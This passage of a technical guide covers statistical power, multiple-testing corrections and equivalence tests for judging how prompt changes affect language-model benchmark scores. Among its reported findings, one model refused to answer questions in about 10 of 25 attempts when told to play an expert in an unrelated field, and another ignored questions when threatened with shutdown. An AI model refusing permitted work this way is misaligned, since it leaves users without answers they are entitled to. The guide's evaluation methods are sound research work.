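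Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that language researchers often ran tests with too little power. They estimated the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a test would detect with 80% power, for the tasks in GLUE, then a popular collection of language-understanding tests. On MRPC, which has 1,725 questions about whether two sentences mean the same thing, the minimum was 1.6 points, but papers claiming a new record had improved on earlier models by only 0.6 points on average. Larger tests could detect smaller effects. On QNLI, which has 5,463 questions, the minimum was 0.55 points, and the average claimed improvement was 1.3. Studies based on human ratings, which evaluators might use to measure side effects on tone, usually had less power. The most common design at one 2019 conference, with three raters and 100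 items, could typically detect only differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The formula for the minimum detectable effect

A two-sided test with a 5% threshold finds an effect significant when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Suppose the instruction truly lowers accuracy by δ. Estimates from repeated evaluations would then scatter around −δ, and 80% of them would fall below −δ + 0.84 standard errors. For 80% of the estimates to be significant, that point has to coincide with the significance limit, −1.96 standard errors. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. With the standard error of a paired comparison written out, this becomes

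δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) × √((D + P/K)/n)

- δ is the minimum detectable effect, written as a fraction, so 0.03 means 3 points.
- α is the probability of a false positive when there is no effect. For α = 0.05, z_α/2 is 1.96.
- β is the probability of missing an effect of size δ, so the power is 1 − β. For 80% power, β is 0.20 and z_β is 0.84.
- D and P are the data variance and prediction variance of the paired difference.
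- K is the number of answers per question and prompt, and n is the number of questions.

Solving for n gives the number of questions needed to detect a chosen effect:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (D + P/K)/δ²

With the usual error rates, the first factor is 7.85. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many questions. Raising the power to 90% takes about a third more questions, and lowering α to 0.01, as an evaluator might when running many tests, takes about half more. If the questions are in related groups, the evaluator also has to multiply n by the design effect.

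In the 500-question example, D is 0.02 and P is 0.11. The minimum detectable effect is about 4.5 points at K = 1 and 2.2 points at K = 10. Unlimited answers would lower it only to 1.8 points.

The minimum detectable effect is larger than the smallest significant result. At K = 1, any measured drop of more than 3.1 points is significant, but a true drop of exactly that size will be missed in half of all evaluations. Kübler and colleagues report that their one-sided test can attribute a measured drop of 0.3 points to a real degradation. But with 25,282 questions and about 9% of the results changing, as in their experiment with compressed models, a true drop of 0.3 points would be significant only about half the time.

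### Miller's examples

Miller first considers scores without prediction noise, such as next-token probabilities, and sets D to 1/9. Detecting a difference of 3 points then requires 7.85 × (1/9)/0.03² ≈ 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The 1/9 comes from the arithmetic slip mentioned earlier. With evenly spread scores and a correlation of 0.5, D should be 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 730 questions.

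The second example adds prediction noise. Each prompt or model has a prediction variance of 1/6, so P is 1/3. On 198 questions, raising K from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points (13.3 and 7.6 with conventional rounding). These figures are calculated from assumed variances, although *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes the reduction as measured.

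The recommendation of 1,000 questions depends heavily on there being no prediction noise. With the noise in Miller's second example, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 3,900 questions at K = 1 and 1,260 at K = 10.

### Why one prompt pair may need fewer questions

Miller's variances describe two different models with success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two prompts on one model usually share their easy and hard questions, which makes D smaller, and P is smaller when few questions are of middling difficulty. The number of questions needed to detect a 3-point effect then falls considerably:

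| Assumptions | D | P | Questions at K = 1 | Questions at K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller's second example | 0.11 | 0.33 | 3,900 | 1,260 |
| 500-question example | 0.02 | 0.11 | 1,130 | 270 |

With one answer per prompt, D + P is approximately the turnover, the share of questions whose result changes. Card and colleagues show that when two systems differ by 2 points, a test with 500 questions has a power of only about 25% if turnover is 10%, but is large enough if turnover is 2.5%. Wang's rule of thumb puts the paired variance near p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for a model with 80% accuracy. At that variance, detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 1,400 questions at K = 1.

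In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems under a detailed and a minimal prompt, and sampled five answers per problem and prompt. On average, a model's five answers all passed or all failed on about 80% of the problems. The researchers calculate that their design could not detect prompt effects below about 5 points with 80% power. With 99 questions and K = 5, Miller's variances would give a minimum detectable effect of about 12 points, and those of the 500-question example would give 5.8. The low sampling temperature of 0.3 probably made answers more repeatable than they would be in many products.

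An instruction whose effect varies widely between questions has a larger D and needs more questions than these figures suggest. A pilot run can check this:

1. Draw about 100 questions at random and sample five answers to each under both prompts. If the questions come in clusters, Miller recommends drawing whole clusters.
2. Estimate P and D, using the small-K correction for D.
3. Put these values into the formula for n, with a δ chosen beforehand. The effect measured in the pilot is too noisy to serve as δ.
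4. Add a margin, as Jarmak advises, because a small pilot can understate the variance.

The margin matters most for D, because an estimate of it from 100 questions can easily be off by half. If D is really 0.03 instead of 0.02, detecting a 3-point difference at K = 10 takes about 360 questions instead of 270.

The evaluator should fix n before the main run. Card and colleagues warn that adding data until the result becomes significant can always produce significance, even with no real effect.

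### Dividing a budget between questions and answers

New questions are worth more than repeated answers but usually cost more, so the best split of a budget depends on both costs. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of answers for a single score from them. For a comparison of two prompts, the same derivation gives

K = √((P/D) × (C/c))

where C is the cost of a new question and c is the cost of one more pair of answers, one under each prompt.

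Suppose a question costs $20 to write and check, a pair of answers costs $1, and the budget is $10,000. With the variances of the 500-question example, the best K is √(5.5 × 20), or about 10:

| Answers per question and prompt (K) | Questions within the budget | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 476 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 400 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 333 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 250 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 83 | 4.5 |

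Any K from 5 to 20 works nearly as well, so a rough estimate of P/D is enough. Comparing prompts justifies more repeated answers per question than measuring a single score does. For a typical model's score in Zhou and colleagues' data, five answers per question would be best only if a new question cost as much as about 88 answers. In the 500-question example, five is best when a new question costs as much as about nine answers.

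In simulations with MMLU, Messing found that only adding questions stopped improving results once the questions ran out. Repeating every call three times from the start did even worse, with 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a strategy that chose between new questions, new wordings and repeats. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the agreement between repeated runs to narrow the interval around a score. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, its intervals were typically 31% narrower than those from uniform random sampling with the same 1,100 outputs. These intervals are for single scores, so the improvement may differ when comparing prompts.

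A claim only about accuracy on a benchmark can be tested by running the benchmark enough times. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference between two agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

The required number of runs can be much higher when each run also produces a new prompt or harness. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) compares methods for automatically improving agents, and each method's results vary between attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, detecting a difference of 3.4 points between two methods takes 23 independent runs of each, and detecting a difference of 1.2 points takes 181. On SpreadsheetBench, the numbers are 5 and 33 runs. A developer who wants to know whether model-written instructions are generally harmful would likewise need to generate many instructions.

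### Rare behaviours

Some side effects concern behaviours that almost never occur, such as deleting a user's files. For independent trials under each prompt, the number of trials needed per prompt is

n = 7.85 × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)]/(p_B − p_A)²

where p_A and p_B are the rates of the behaviour under the two prompts. The table shows some examples with 80% power:

| Rate under A | Rate under B | Trials per prompt |
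|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 5% | 280 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 50% | 51% | 39,200 |

A one-point change is easier to detect near zero than near 50%, because rare events have low variance. But a test with a few hundred questions will usually miss a change from 1% to 2%, even though that change doubles the number of incidents. With 2,300 trials per condition, the evaluator would expect only about 23 incidents under A and 46 under B.

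Pairing helps little if a rare behaviour can occur on almost any question, because knowing that a question caused an incident under A then barely helps predict whether it will cause one under B. Pairing helps more if a few questions cause most incidents, but repeated answers to those questions are not independent trials.

An evaluator can reduce the number of trials needed by choosing situations that provoke the behaviour. If the rates there are 10% and 20%, 200 trials per prompt are enough. The measured increase then applies to those situations, and the increase in ordinary use could be much smaller.

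Often the behaviour does not occur at all. If its true rate is p, the probability of seeing no incidents in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of about 3/n for the rate, with 95% confidence:

| Trials without an incident | Upper limit for the rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The two-sided interval used earlier for 50 unchanged questions allows 2.5% in each tail, so its upper limit is higher, at 7%. Even after 1,000 trials without an incident, a rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 incidents per million requests, remains possible. This limit applies to actual use only if the test questions resemble it.

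Finding no incidents under A and a few under B is weak evidence that the instruction caused them. If the instruction has no effect and both prompts get the same number of trials, each incident is equally likely to occur under either prompt. Five incidents under B and none under A give a two-sided p-value of about 0.06, and six give about 0.03.

### How weak tests exaggerate effects

Weak tests also produce misleading significant results. When power is low, an estimate can usually pass the significance limit only if chance has made the effect look larger than it is. In the 500-question example at K = 1, the limit is 3.1 points, so a true drop of 1 point can be significant only if the estimate is at least three times too large or has the wrong sign. The table shows what happens on average, using the normal approximation:

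| True drop (points) | Power at K = 1 | Average size of significant effects at K = 1 (points) | Power at K = 10 | Average size of significant effects at K = 10 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.9 | 25% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 24% | 4.1 | 72% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 46% | 4.4 | 97% | 3.1 |

At K = 1, significant results look much the same whether the true drop is 1 point or 3. When the true drop is 1 point, about one in twenty significant results shows an improvement instead.

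Card and colleagues obtained similar figures by simulation. They assumed that the better model alone solves 6% of questions and the other alone solves 4%, a difference of 2 percentage points. They drew many artificial test sets from these probabilities, ran McNemar's test on each and counted the significant results. With 500 questions, the significant results exaggerated the true difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 questions, the power was nearly 80% and the factor fell to 1.1. Simulation also works for exact tests and small benchmarks, where the formula based on the normal distribution is less accurate.

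Singling out a result because it is large causes the same exaggeration, even without a significance test. Jarmak describes a run in which one configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single task, with a gap of 0.300, accounted for the lead. After three new runs of each configuration, the lead was 0.0035 and the gap on that task was zero. The 3% drop that led Anthropic to withdraw its length limit may also overstate the true effect, since it stood out among a broader set of evaluations.

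A replication on new data, with a sample large enough to detect a smaller effect than the one first observed, gives a better estimate of the effect size. The first result should not be averaged in, because it was selected for being large.

### Power calculated from the observed effect

Card and colleagues advise against calculating power after a non-significant result by treating the observed effect as the true one, because the answer is just a transformation of the p-value. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, and a p-value of 0.36 to about 15%. Every non-significant result therefore appears to come from a weak test, however many questions the test used. Even a very large benchmark that measures an effect close to zero would get a low observed power, although its result rules out all but tiny effects.

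Power is informative when the evaluator calculates it for an effect size chosen independently of the result. Jarmak recommends using the smallest change that would alter the engineering decision. If a team would remove an instruction over a 2-point loss, a non-significant result from a test that can detect only losses of 4.5 points or more does not settle whether to remove it. The confidence interval then shows which effects are still compatible with the data.

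*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* does use the observed effect, but to estimate how large a benchmark would have to be. Its resolution ratio is

q = n/n*

where n* is the number of questions needed to detect a true effect of the observed size with 80% power. The paper calls a difference resolved if q is at least 1. On the first Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons between models were unresolved, including all 7 with gaps of at most 2 points. No gap above 5 points was unresolved. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, 4 of the 9 differences between neighbours were unresolved despite 12,032 questions, and 6 were unresolved after clustering by subject.

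The paper acknowledges that, for a single comparison, q contains the same information as the p-value. Requiring q to be at least 1 amounts to requiring a p-value of about 0.005 or less. In one comparison of two models on 10,042 questions, the gap was 0.46 points, the p-value was 0.049 and q was about one half. The result was nominally significant, but a test would need about twice as many questions to reliably detect a true gap of that size.

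The paper also identifies a common mistake in calculating n*. Some calculators give the number of questions per model for an unpaired test, and users may multiply it by one minus the correlation to allow for pairing. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, this gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028. The result is too small because the shortcut includes the variance of only one of the two scores being compared. The paper also describes Miller's sample-size formula as unpaired, but the formula is paired because it subtracts the covariance between the scores.

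For the 3-point drop in the 500-question example, q is 0.44 and n* is about 1,130 questions. That could still be too few, because n* is calculated as if the observed drop were the true one. If the true drop is 2 points, detecting it with 80% power at K = 1 takes about 2,550 questions.

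## Testing many instructions, benchmarks and questions at once

A threshold of 0.05 limits the chance of a false positive to 5% per test, so the chance of at least one false positive grows with the number of tests. Suppose an evaluator tests an instruction on 20 independent benchmarks and it has no effect on any of them. The chance that none of the p-values falls below 0.05 is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

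Looking only at the worst of many benchmarks can also make an instruction seem more harmful than it is. If an instruction has no effect on any of 20 benchmarks, and each comparison has a paired standard error of 1.6 points, as in the 500-question example, the largest drop will still average 3.0 points.

### Which tests belong together

A family is a set of tests whose errors the evaluator wants to control together. The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive in the family. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant.

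The evaluator has to judge which tests belong in the family, and should write down the choice before seeing any results. A reasonable rule is to include every test that could have led to the same claim. For the claim "this instruction harms something", that means every benchmark the team ran. If the team named coding as its main concern in advance, the claim "this instruction harms coding" needs only the coding tests. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a statistics library, applies the rule to a ranking of nine models. It highlights the eight pairs of adjacent models but corrects for all 36 possible pairs, because the ranking depends on all of them.

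Whether a result is significant can depend on which comparisons are corrected for together. In their politeness report, Meincke and colleagues compared four prompts on two models and counted a question as solved if at least 51, 90 or 100 of its 100 answers were right, which makes 36 comparisons. Only one difference between "Please" and "I order" was significant: GPT-4o mini solved 6.6 percentage points more questions with "Please" at the 51-answer standard (p = 0.006). A simple correction divides the usual 0.05 limit by the number of comparisons. The result remains significant if the correction covers only the six comparisons between these two prompts (limit 0.0083), but not if it covers all 36 (limit 0.0014).

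### Three corrections applied to one list

Take an invented evaluation of one instruction on eight benchmarks. Each cell under a correction gives the limit for that p-value and the verdict:

| Benchmark | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.001 | 0.0063, significant | 0.0063, significant | 0.0063, significant |
| Tool use | 0.007 | 0.0063, no | 0.0071, significant | 0.0125, significant |
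| Long documents | 0.020 | 0.0063, no | 0.0083, no | 0.0188, significant |
| Mathematics | 0.024 | 0.0063, no | 0.0100, no | 0.0250, significant |
| Translation | 0.040 | 0.0063, no | 0.0125, no | 0.0313, no |
| Science | 0.15 | 0.0063, no | 0.0167, no | 0.0375, no |
| Trivia | 0.42 | 0.0063, no | 0.0250, no | 0.0438, no |
| Safety | 0.80 | 0.0063, no | 0.0500, no | 0.0500, no |

Without correction, five results would be significant.

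Bonferroni's correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here 8, and applies the resulting limit of 0.00625 to each test. Only coding has a p-value below that limit. The correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% because the chance of any false positive cannot exceed the sum of the chances for the individual tests, 8 × 0.00625 = 0.05.

Holm's correction starts with the smallest p-value and compares it with 0.05/8. If it passes, the evaluator compares the next smallest with 0.05/7, then 0.05/6, and so on. At the first failure, the evaluator stops and treats that result and all remaining ones as non-significant. Coding and tool use remain significant here. Holm gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never yields fewer significant results, so Bonferroni's only advantage is simplicity.

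The Benjamini–Hochberg correction controls the false discovery rate. It gives the k-th smallest of m p-values a limit of k × 0.05/m. The largest p-value within its own limit is significant, and so are all smaller ones. Here the largest is the p-value for mathematics, which is 0.024 against a limit of 0.025. The long documents result is therefore also significant, even though its p-value of 0.020 is above its own limit. Over many such analyses, false positives will make up at most 5% of the significant results on average, but a result near the limit can be much more than 5% likely to be false.

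Results on real data differ as widely depending on the correction. Of the 36 prompt comparisons, 12 are significant without correction, 9 under Benjamini–Hochberg and 5 under Holm, based on the printed p-values. *ProactBench* (2026) tested how one of its scores correlates with six existing benchmarks, and found three significant correlations both without correction and under Benjamini–Hochberg, but none under Holm.

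### Screening, final claims and the cost of correction

Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for possible side effects, where a false alarm requires one more run but a missed effect reaches users. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), which analyses edits to prompts, uses it for exploration for similar reasons. If reruns take little compute, an evaluator can even rerun every comparison with an uncorrected p-value below 0.05. Holm is the better choice for a final claim that an instruction harms a particular ability, because even one false claim is a failure at that stage.

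Stricter limits require more data. With Bonferroni over 20 tests, an estimate must be 3.02 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. In the power formula, this raises the minimum detectable effect by about 38%, or the number of questions needed to detect the same effect by about 90%. The number of questions grows slowly after that. For 40 tests, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* calculates 2.11 times as many questions as for one.

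Correction therefore makes it easier to report that an instruction has no significant side effects. In the 500-question example at K = 1, it lowers the chance of detecting a true three-point drop from 46% to 12%. A developer who wants to call an instruction safe should report the uncorrected intervals too, because they show how much harm each benchmark could have missed.

### Instructions that share a baseline

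Suppose an evaluator compares 20 harmless instructions with a single run of prompt A. If that run happened to go well, all 20 will look harmful. When prediction noise is the only noise and is equal in every run, any two of these comparisons have a correlation of 0.5. The chance of at least one false positive is then about 42%, compared with 64% if the comparisons were independent. However, false positives tend to occur together because all the comparisons share a baseline.

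Bonferroni and Holm remain valid under any dependence, though they are stricter than necessary when tests are positively related. Benjamini–Hochberg's guarantee covers independent tests and many positively related ones, but not every kind of dependence. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, considers Bonferroni a poor fit for comparisons on the same items. Resampling can measure the dependence and set a more suitable limit:

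1. Subtract each instruction's average paired difference from its differences, so that every average effect becomes zero.
2. Draw questions at random with replacement, keeping all 20 differences on a question together.
3. Divide each instruction's new average by its standard error and record the largest of the 20 ratios, ignoring signs.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. A measured effect is significant if its ratio exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima.

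At a correlation of 0.5, the limit would be about 2.91 standard errors instead of Bonferroni's 3.02, which reduces the number of questions needed by only about 6%. The reduction grows as the tests become more correlated. Sampling more answers under A also helps, because all 20 comparisons use them.

### Expert and toddler personas

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a large search of this kind from the Wharton School, tested whether telling a model to be an expert makes it more accurate. The study used six models, 198 questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 from MMLU-Pro, with 25 answers per question and prompt. The twelve prompt conditions were a baseline, eight kinds of expert, a layperson, a young child and a toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese".

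Most expert personas had no significant effect. On GPQA Diamond, only the young child persona produced a significant gain, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 points (p = 0.005). On MMLU-Pro, five expert personas raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy, including the engineering expert, which raised it by 8.9 points (p = 0.002).

Wharton's online summary of the study mentions no correction for multiple tests. Testing eight personas on six models makes 48 comparisons with the baseline on one benchmark alone, so the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of about 0.001 or less. Neither the child persona's gain nor the engineering expert's meets this limit. Both also fail the Holm correction, because too few other results were significant to relax the limit enough. If no persona had an effect, 48 tests would still produce about one significant gain on average, so chance is enough to explain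 the child persona's gain. Basil and colleagues describe both gains as possible quirks of the models, which assumes that the gains are real. The engineering expert's gain is somewhat more credible because four other expert personas also helped, but all five were tested on the same questions against the same baseline, so their results are not independent.

The evidence of harm is stronger. All three low-knowledge personas lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, and the toddler persona lowered GPT-4o's. On MMLU-Pro, there were nine significant losses, where chance alone would produce one or two. The summary gives no p-values for these losses, so we can't tell which would remain significant after a Holm correction. They are at least in the direction one would expect from a prompt that asks for ignorance.

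Multiple testing cannot explain the largest side effect. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played an expert in an unrelated field, it refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of 25 attempts per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

Reading the answers can support a statistical result, as an earlier report from the same group shows. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared eight threats, bribes and appeals with a baseline on five models. Of the 40 comparisons on GPQA Diamond, 5 were significant, and 2 would be expected by chance. Gemini 1.5 Flash did significantly worse when the prompt wrapped the question in an email that threatened to shut the model down. Its answers showed that it did worse because it often responded to the email and ignored the question.

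### Large swings on single questions

Testing questions individually involves many more tests. The politeness report lists the 20 questions on which GPT-4o's accuracy differed most between "Please" and "I order", and states that the p-values are uncorrected. For a question that the model gets right half the time, the difference in accuracy between two sets of 100 answers has a standard error of 7 points. Among 198 such questions, the largest difference would typically be about 20 points even if politeness had no effect. The smallest differences on the list, 22 and 23 points, are near that level, while the largest, 61 and 63 points, are far above it. Seventeen of the 20 differences are significant after a Bonferroni correction for 198 tests.

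These 17 results still need a rerun. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so the answers varied because of things such as rounding on busy servers. The test treats all 100 answers as independent, but answers from one session may have shared those conditions. Repeating the 17 questions on another day would show whether the swings last, and adding other polite and commanding sentences would show whether politeness causes them.

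The later report on threats and bribes found swings of up to 36 points on single GPQA questions, with 25 answers per prompt. This is much weaker evidence, because if a model got each of 198 questions right half the time, about three would differ by at least 36 points by chance in each comparison, and the researchers made 40 comparisons. They concluded that nobody can reliably predict which questions a prompt will help, but we would also expect that if many of the swings were noise.

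### Planned and exploratory tests

Evaluators specify planned tests before seeing the results and add exploratory tests afterwards, often because something in the data looked interesting. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, report corrections for both kinds of test. They gave models engineering problems about beams and spinning disks, roughly half of which were physically impossible. An added instruction awarded one point for a right answer, minus nine for a wrong one and zero for declining. This instruction should have made models reject more of the impossible problems, but it could also have made them reject more solvable ones.

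The study made 40 paired comparisons, 28 of them fixed in writing before the main experiment. The exploratory ones tested a Python tool and an extra model. Four results show the difference:

| Model and outcome | Without and with the instruction | p-value | Holm-adjusted, all 40 | Holm-adjusted, 28 planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, solvable beams rejected | 0 and 16 of 20 | 0.00003 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
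| Opus 4.8, impossible disks rejected | 5 and 18 of 18 | 0.0002 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, impossible beams rejected | 2 and 14 of 20 | 0.002 | 0.070 | 0.048 |
| GPT-6-Luna, solvable disks rejected | 3 and 13 of 18 | 0.002 | 0.072 | not planned |

An adjusted p-value already includes the correction, so readers can compare it directly with 0.05. Eleven of the 40 results were significant before correction, two after Holm correction over all 40, and three after Holm correction over the 28. Haiku's rejection of solvable beams is therefore a well-supported side effect.

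Gemini's result is significant only in the planned family of tests. That family is legitimate to use because Yang and Wang fixed it in advance, though they had already run a pilot. But the p-values of 0.070 and 0.048 come from the same 20 beams, so an evaluator should not treat one as a failure and the other as proof. GPT-6-Luna's ten additional false alarms, with none in the other direction, justify a new test, even though that comparison was exploratory.

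Including comparisons that cannot reach significance also makes the correction stricter than necessary. In 15 of the 40 comparisons, no result changed between the prompts. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) leaves such comparisons out of its families of tests. This is sound for McNemar's test, because the number of discordant pairs does not indicate which prompt did better. With the remaining 25 tests, all four results in the table would be significant after the Holm correction.

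### Checking results before the run is finished

Repeating a test as the data come in is another form of multiple testing. Suppose an evaluator tests after every 100 questions, up to 500, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. If the instruction has no effect, the chance of a false positive is about 14%, and with 20 equally spaced checks it is about 25%. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) notes that people routinely stop evaluations early because of budgets or interim results. Stopping early does not raise the false positive rate if the reason is unrelated to the scores, such as a provider withdrawing the model.

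If the evaluator fixes the number of checks in advance, a stricter p-value threshold at each check can keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. For five equally spaced checks, that threshold is p ≤ 0.016.

Other methods allow any number of checks. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform, explains them through betting. A gambler bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it. For two prompts, the gambler can start with $1 and bet 20% of the current money that each discordant pair will be a loss. The money is multiplied by 1.2 after every loss and by 0.8 after every gain. If the instruction is harmless and the questions come in random order, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, so the evaluator can check after every question and stop at $20.

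In the 500-question example, 40 losses and 25 gains leave the gambler with $5.55, well short of $20. A one-sided McNemar test on the same counts gives a p-value of 0.041, so being able to stop at any time makes the test less sensitive. For a leaderboard with 12,032 questions, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* reports that such a test needs 2.15 times as many questions as a test of fixed size. Stopping early can save some of these extra questions when the effect is large, but according to *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of efficient evaluation, close comparisons may need almost the full benchmark. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) extends the approach to ten groups of questions at once while controlling the family-wise error rate.

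### Confirmation on fresh questions

The most convincing answer to a multiple-testing problem is a second experiment. The evaluator screens many benchmarks or instructions with a lenient threshold, then retests only the results that suggest a shift, using questions that were not part of the screening. If only one result is retested, the second experiment is a single test and needs no correction for the earlier 20. If four are retested, the evaluator corrects for four tests.

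An instruction with no effect has a 5% chance of appearing significant on one benchmark and a 2.5% chance of then being significant in the same direction on fresh questions. Over 20 benchmarks, the chance that any false positive passes both tests is about 2.5%. Collecting new answers to the old questions doesn't give the same protection, because it reduces only prediction noise.

A follow-up test usually finds a smaller effect than the initial screening did, because selecting large results exaggerates effects, just as weak tests do. Suppose true effects across benchmarks are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, and measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard error of 1.6 points. The expected true effect is then 1²/(1² + 1.6²), or 28%, of the measured one, so a measured drop of 4 points suggests a true drop of about 1.1 points.

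*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this shrinkage in systems that repeatedly propose rewrites and keep the highest-scoring one. When the systems chose a winner using only 16 questions, its advantage on other questions was 1% to 51% of its advantage on those 16. Winners' scores overstated their advantage by 5.0 points on average, and a correction similar to the one above reduced the error to 0.6 points.

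The same problem affects published prompting techniques. *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* describes new tests on seven models of several such techniques, including emotional appeals and asking the model to reread the question.

Fresh questions also have to leave room for the score to change. On the original beam problems, Yang and Wang found that Opus 5 rejected 10 of 20 impossible problems when it gave one verdict for the whole reply, and 14 when it gave a verdict for each quantity. For the main confirmation, they wrote new problems and added a sheet stating the physical limit. The three models tested then rejected 79 of 80 impossible problems with one format and 80 of 80 with the other, so the comparison could hardly have shown a gain. In a version without the limit, Opus 5 again rejected four more beam problems when it gave separate verdicts,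 but it rejected fewer disk problems.

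## How large an effect must be to count as a side effect

When the score drops under prompt B, the evaluator needs to know whether the drop is distinguishable from zero, whether it is large enough to matter, and whether the instruction caused it. A significance test addresses only the first question.

### Significant but trivial, or serious but not significant

Suppose an instruction lowers accuracy by 0.4 points on a benchmark of 50,000 questions, with a 95% interval of −0.7 to −0.1. The drop is significant (p = 0.013), but few users would notice a loss of at most 0.7 points. In the 500-question example, with one answer per prompt, the interval was −6.1 to +0.1. That drop is not significant, yet the instruction may be lowering accuracy by six points. A developer who removes instructions only after a significant result would act on the trivial loss and ignore the one that may be serious.

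Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, reports a statistically significant drop in quality that was too small to matter by the study's own standard. The study tested ways of making language models faster or cheaper to run. A grader rated answers to 220 prompts on a seven-point scale, and Kaplan decided beforehand to treat differences below 0.3 points as unimportant. One technique, speculative decoding, lets a small model propose tokens that the main model accepts or rejects. In its strict form, it provably leaves the main model's distribution of answers unchanged, apart from rounding. Yet on a Llama model the ratings fell by 0.14 points, with a 95% interval of −0.27 to −0.01, which excludes zero but stays within the 0.3-point limit. Kaplan attributes the drop to this implementation on this model, because the technique itself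 cannot lower quality.

Even that small average loss may matter for some tasks. On hard mathematics and programming problems, the loss was 0.46 points, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.81. An evaluator who cares about particular tasks should therefore judge the effect on those tasks as well as the average.

The design of the test, rather than a confidence interval, determines whether a drop can be attributed to the prompt. Relevant design choices include interleaved runs, blind grading and, for claims about the instruction's meaning, placebo edits.

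### Why no number of points works as a threshold

A rule such as "ignore drops below 2 points" would be convenient, but the same drop means different things in different tests. The table uses the variances of the 500-question example and gives all drops in percentage points. The column for 20 tests uses the Bonferroni correction, and the last column uses 90% intervals:

| Questions (n) | Answers per question and prompt (K) | Smallest significant drop, one test | Smallest significant drop, 20 tests | Largest measured drop that rules out a true loss of 2 points |
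|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 3.1 | 4.9 | None (requires a measured gain of 0.6) |
| 500 | 10 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

A measured drop of 2 points could easily be noise if the evaluation has 500 questions and samples one answer to each. With ten answers to each question, the drop is significant on its own, but not if it is one of 20 results. With 2,000 questions and ten answers to each, the drop is clearly real.

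How large a drop in success rate matters depends on what each failure costs. Suppose a request for brevity saves one cent per task, and each additional failed task costs a user 50 cents. The request saves money overall if it lowers the success rate by less than 0.01/0.50, or 2 percentage points. If a failure means lost files and costs $20, that threshold falls to 0.05 points, and ruling out a drop that small would take 1,600 times as many questions. For such severe harms, it is more practical to test the dangerous behaviour directly, in situations that provoke it.

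### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

The equivalence margin is the largest change that would be too small to matter, and it is fixed in advance. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) traces tests based on such margins to drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

An equivalence test, unlike an ordinary significance test, starts from the assumption that the effect is at least as large as the margin, and the evaluator needs enough data to reject that assumption.

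The usual method is called two one-sided tests. Suppose that the 500-question benchmark with K = 10 gives an estimate of −0.5 points with a standard error of 0.79, and the margin is 2 points. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Assume that the instruction lowers accuracy by 2 points or more. The estimate is 1.5 points above −2, which is 1.5/0.79 = 1.90 standard errors. If the true loss were exactly 2 points, the probability of an estimate at least this high would be 0.029. For larger losses it would be lower still.
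2. Assume that the instruction raises accuracy by 2 points or more. The estimate is 2.5 points below +2, or 3.16 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.0008.
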